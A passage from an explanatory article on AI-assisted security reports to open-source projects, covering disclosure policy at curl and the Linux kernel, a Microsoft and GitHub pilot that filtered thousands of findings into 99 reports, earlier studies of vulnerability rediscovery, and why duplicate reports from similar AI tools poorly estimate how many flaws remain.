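Secrecy also still has some value if triage is the hard part. An attacker with a thousand unverified findings doesn't know which ones work, and a public report with a reproducer identifies one that does. This is a good reason for the kernel's rule against publishing reproducers. Anil Madhavapeddy argues, in an article covered by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that agents can build an exploit from even much smaller public clues. curl still handles high and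 critical vulnerabilities in private, and Stenberg admits that handling the lesser ones in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

Stenberg has also argued against ignoring AI-assisted reports, in reply to people who object to AI in general. Stenberg finds the reports mostly accurate and argues that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed hurts users. Valsorda also wants the flaws fixed, but doubts that answering strangers is the best way to do it. Both positions allow for reports that include work the maintainers would otherwise have to do. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to write a patch and add "some real value" of their own.

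### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft tested this kind of report in a pilot with MDASH. They turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes how Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate reports. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project on average. By 15 November 2026, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of those fixes.

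If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. The figures don't show how many of the rest were false, because the total also includes duplicates and possibly real bugs that were too minor to report. The other 44 reports aren't necessarily wrong, since the maintainers may not have reached them yet.

The pilot moved work from the maintainers to the finders. An ImageMagick maintainer said reading and understanding one security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before repair could begin. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck had shifted from discovery to repair, which depends on the maintainers' limited time. Only about a seventh of the 99 reports had led to a released fix by mid-November, which fits that account.

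### Rediscovery before language models

Researchers were interested in duplicate discovery long before language models, mainly because governments keep some vulnerabilities secret for their own use. If others soon find the same flaws, secrecy leaves the public exposed for little benefit.

Two studies from 2017 gave very different rates of rediscovery. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were discovered independently at least twice within a year. They used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 previously secret vulnerabilities and their exploits. They estimated that someone else would find and make public about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year.

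The studies counted different things. The first covered popular software with many people reporting to the same vendors, where duplicates are easy to see. The second counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any flaw that another government or criminal group found and kept secret. Neither rate should be applied to flaws found by language models, since the kernel's developers now see duplicates within days.

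### Duplicates as evidence of what remains

The overlap between two independent finders' results could in principle be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities, just as with two passes. But people who use the same model with similar prompts are not independent.

Suppose a program has 200 flaws and two people each find 30. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the searches were independent, they would have 4.5 flaws in common on average. But if both use the same setup, and it can reach only 60 of the flaws, they will have about 15 in common. The two-sample formula then gives 30 × 30 / 15, or 60 flaws, which is the number the setup can reach but less than a third of the real total.

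Finders also tend to search the same parts of the code at the same time, for example when a new model comes out or a project publishes an advisory. This produces a burst of duplicate reports about a few flaws, which give no information about the rest of the code.

Other habits make the overlap between finders look smaller than it is. A careful finder who sees a matching public issue won't send a report, so curl's new policy should reduce duplicates even if people keep finding the same flaws. Fast repairs also reduce duplicates. If someone new finds the same flaw every ten days on average, a project that takes 30 days to fix it can expect three duplicates, while one that takes three days can expect 0.3, though both may have the same number of flaws left in their code.

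The November scan of curl shows that a large number of duplicate reports may be a poor guide to how many problems remain. By then, outsiders had been sending curl AI-assisted reports for months. Stenberg thought that someone else would probably have found and reported the scanner's 45 findings eventually. Yet 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems that still needed attention. The maintainers classed five findings as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, with no category for duplicates.

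A project could learn more from duplicate reports by recording each one instead of just closing it, and by asking each reporter which model and harness they used and when they found the flaw. If almost all the duplicates come from people using the same tool, they are weak evidence about the code as a whole.
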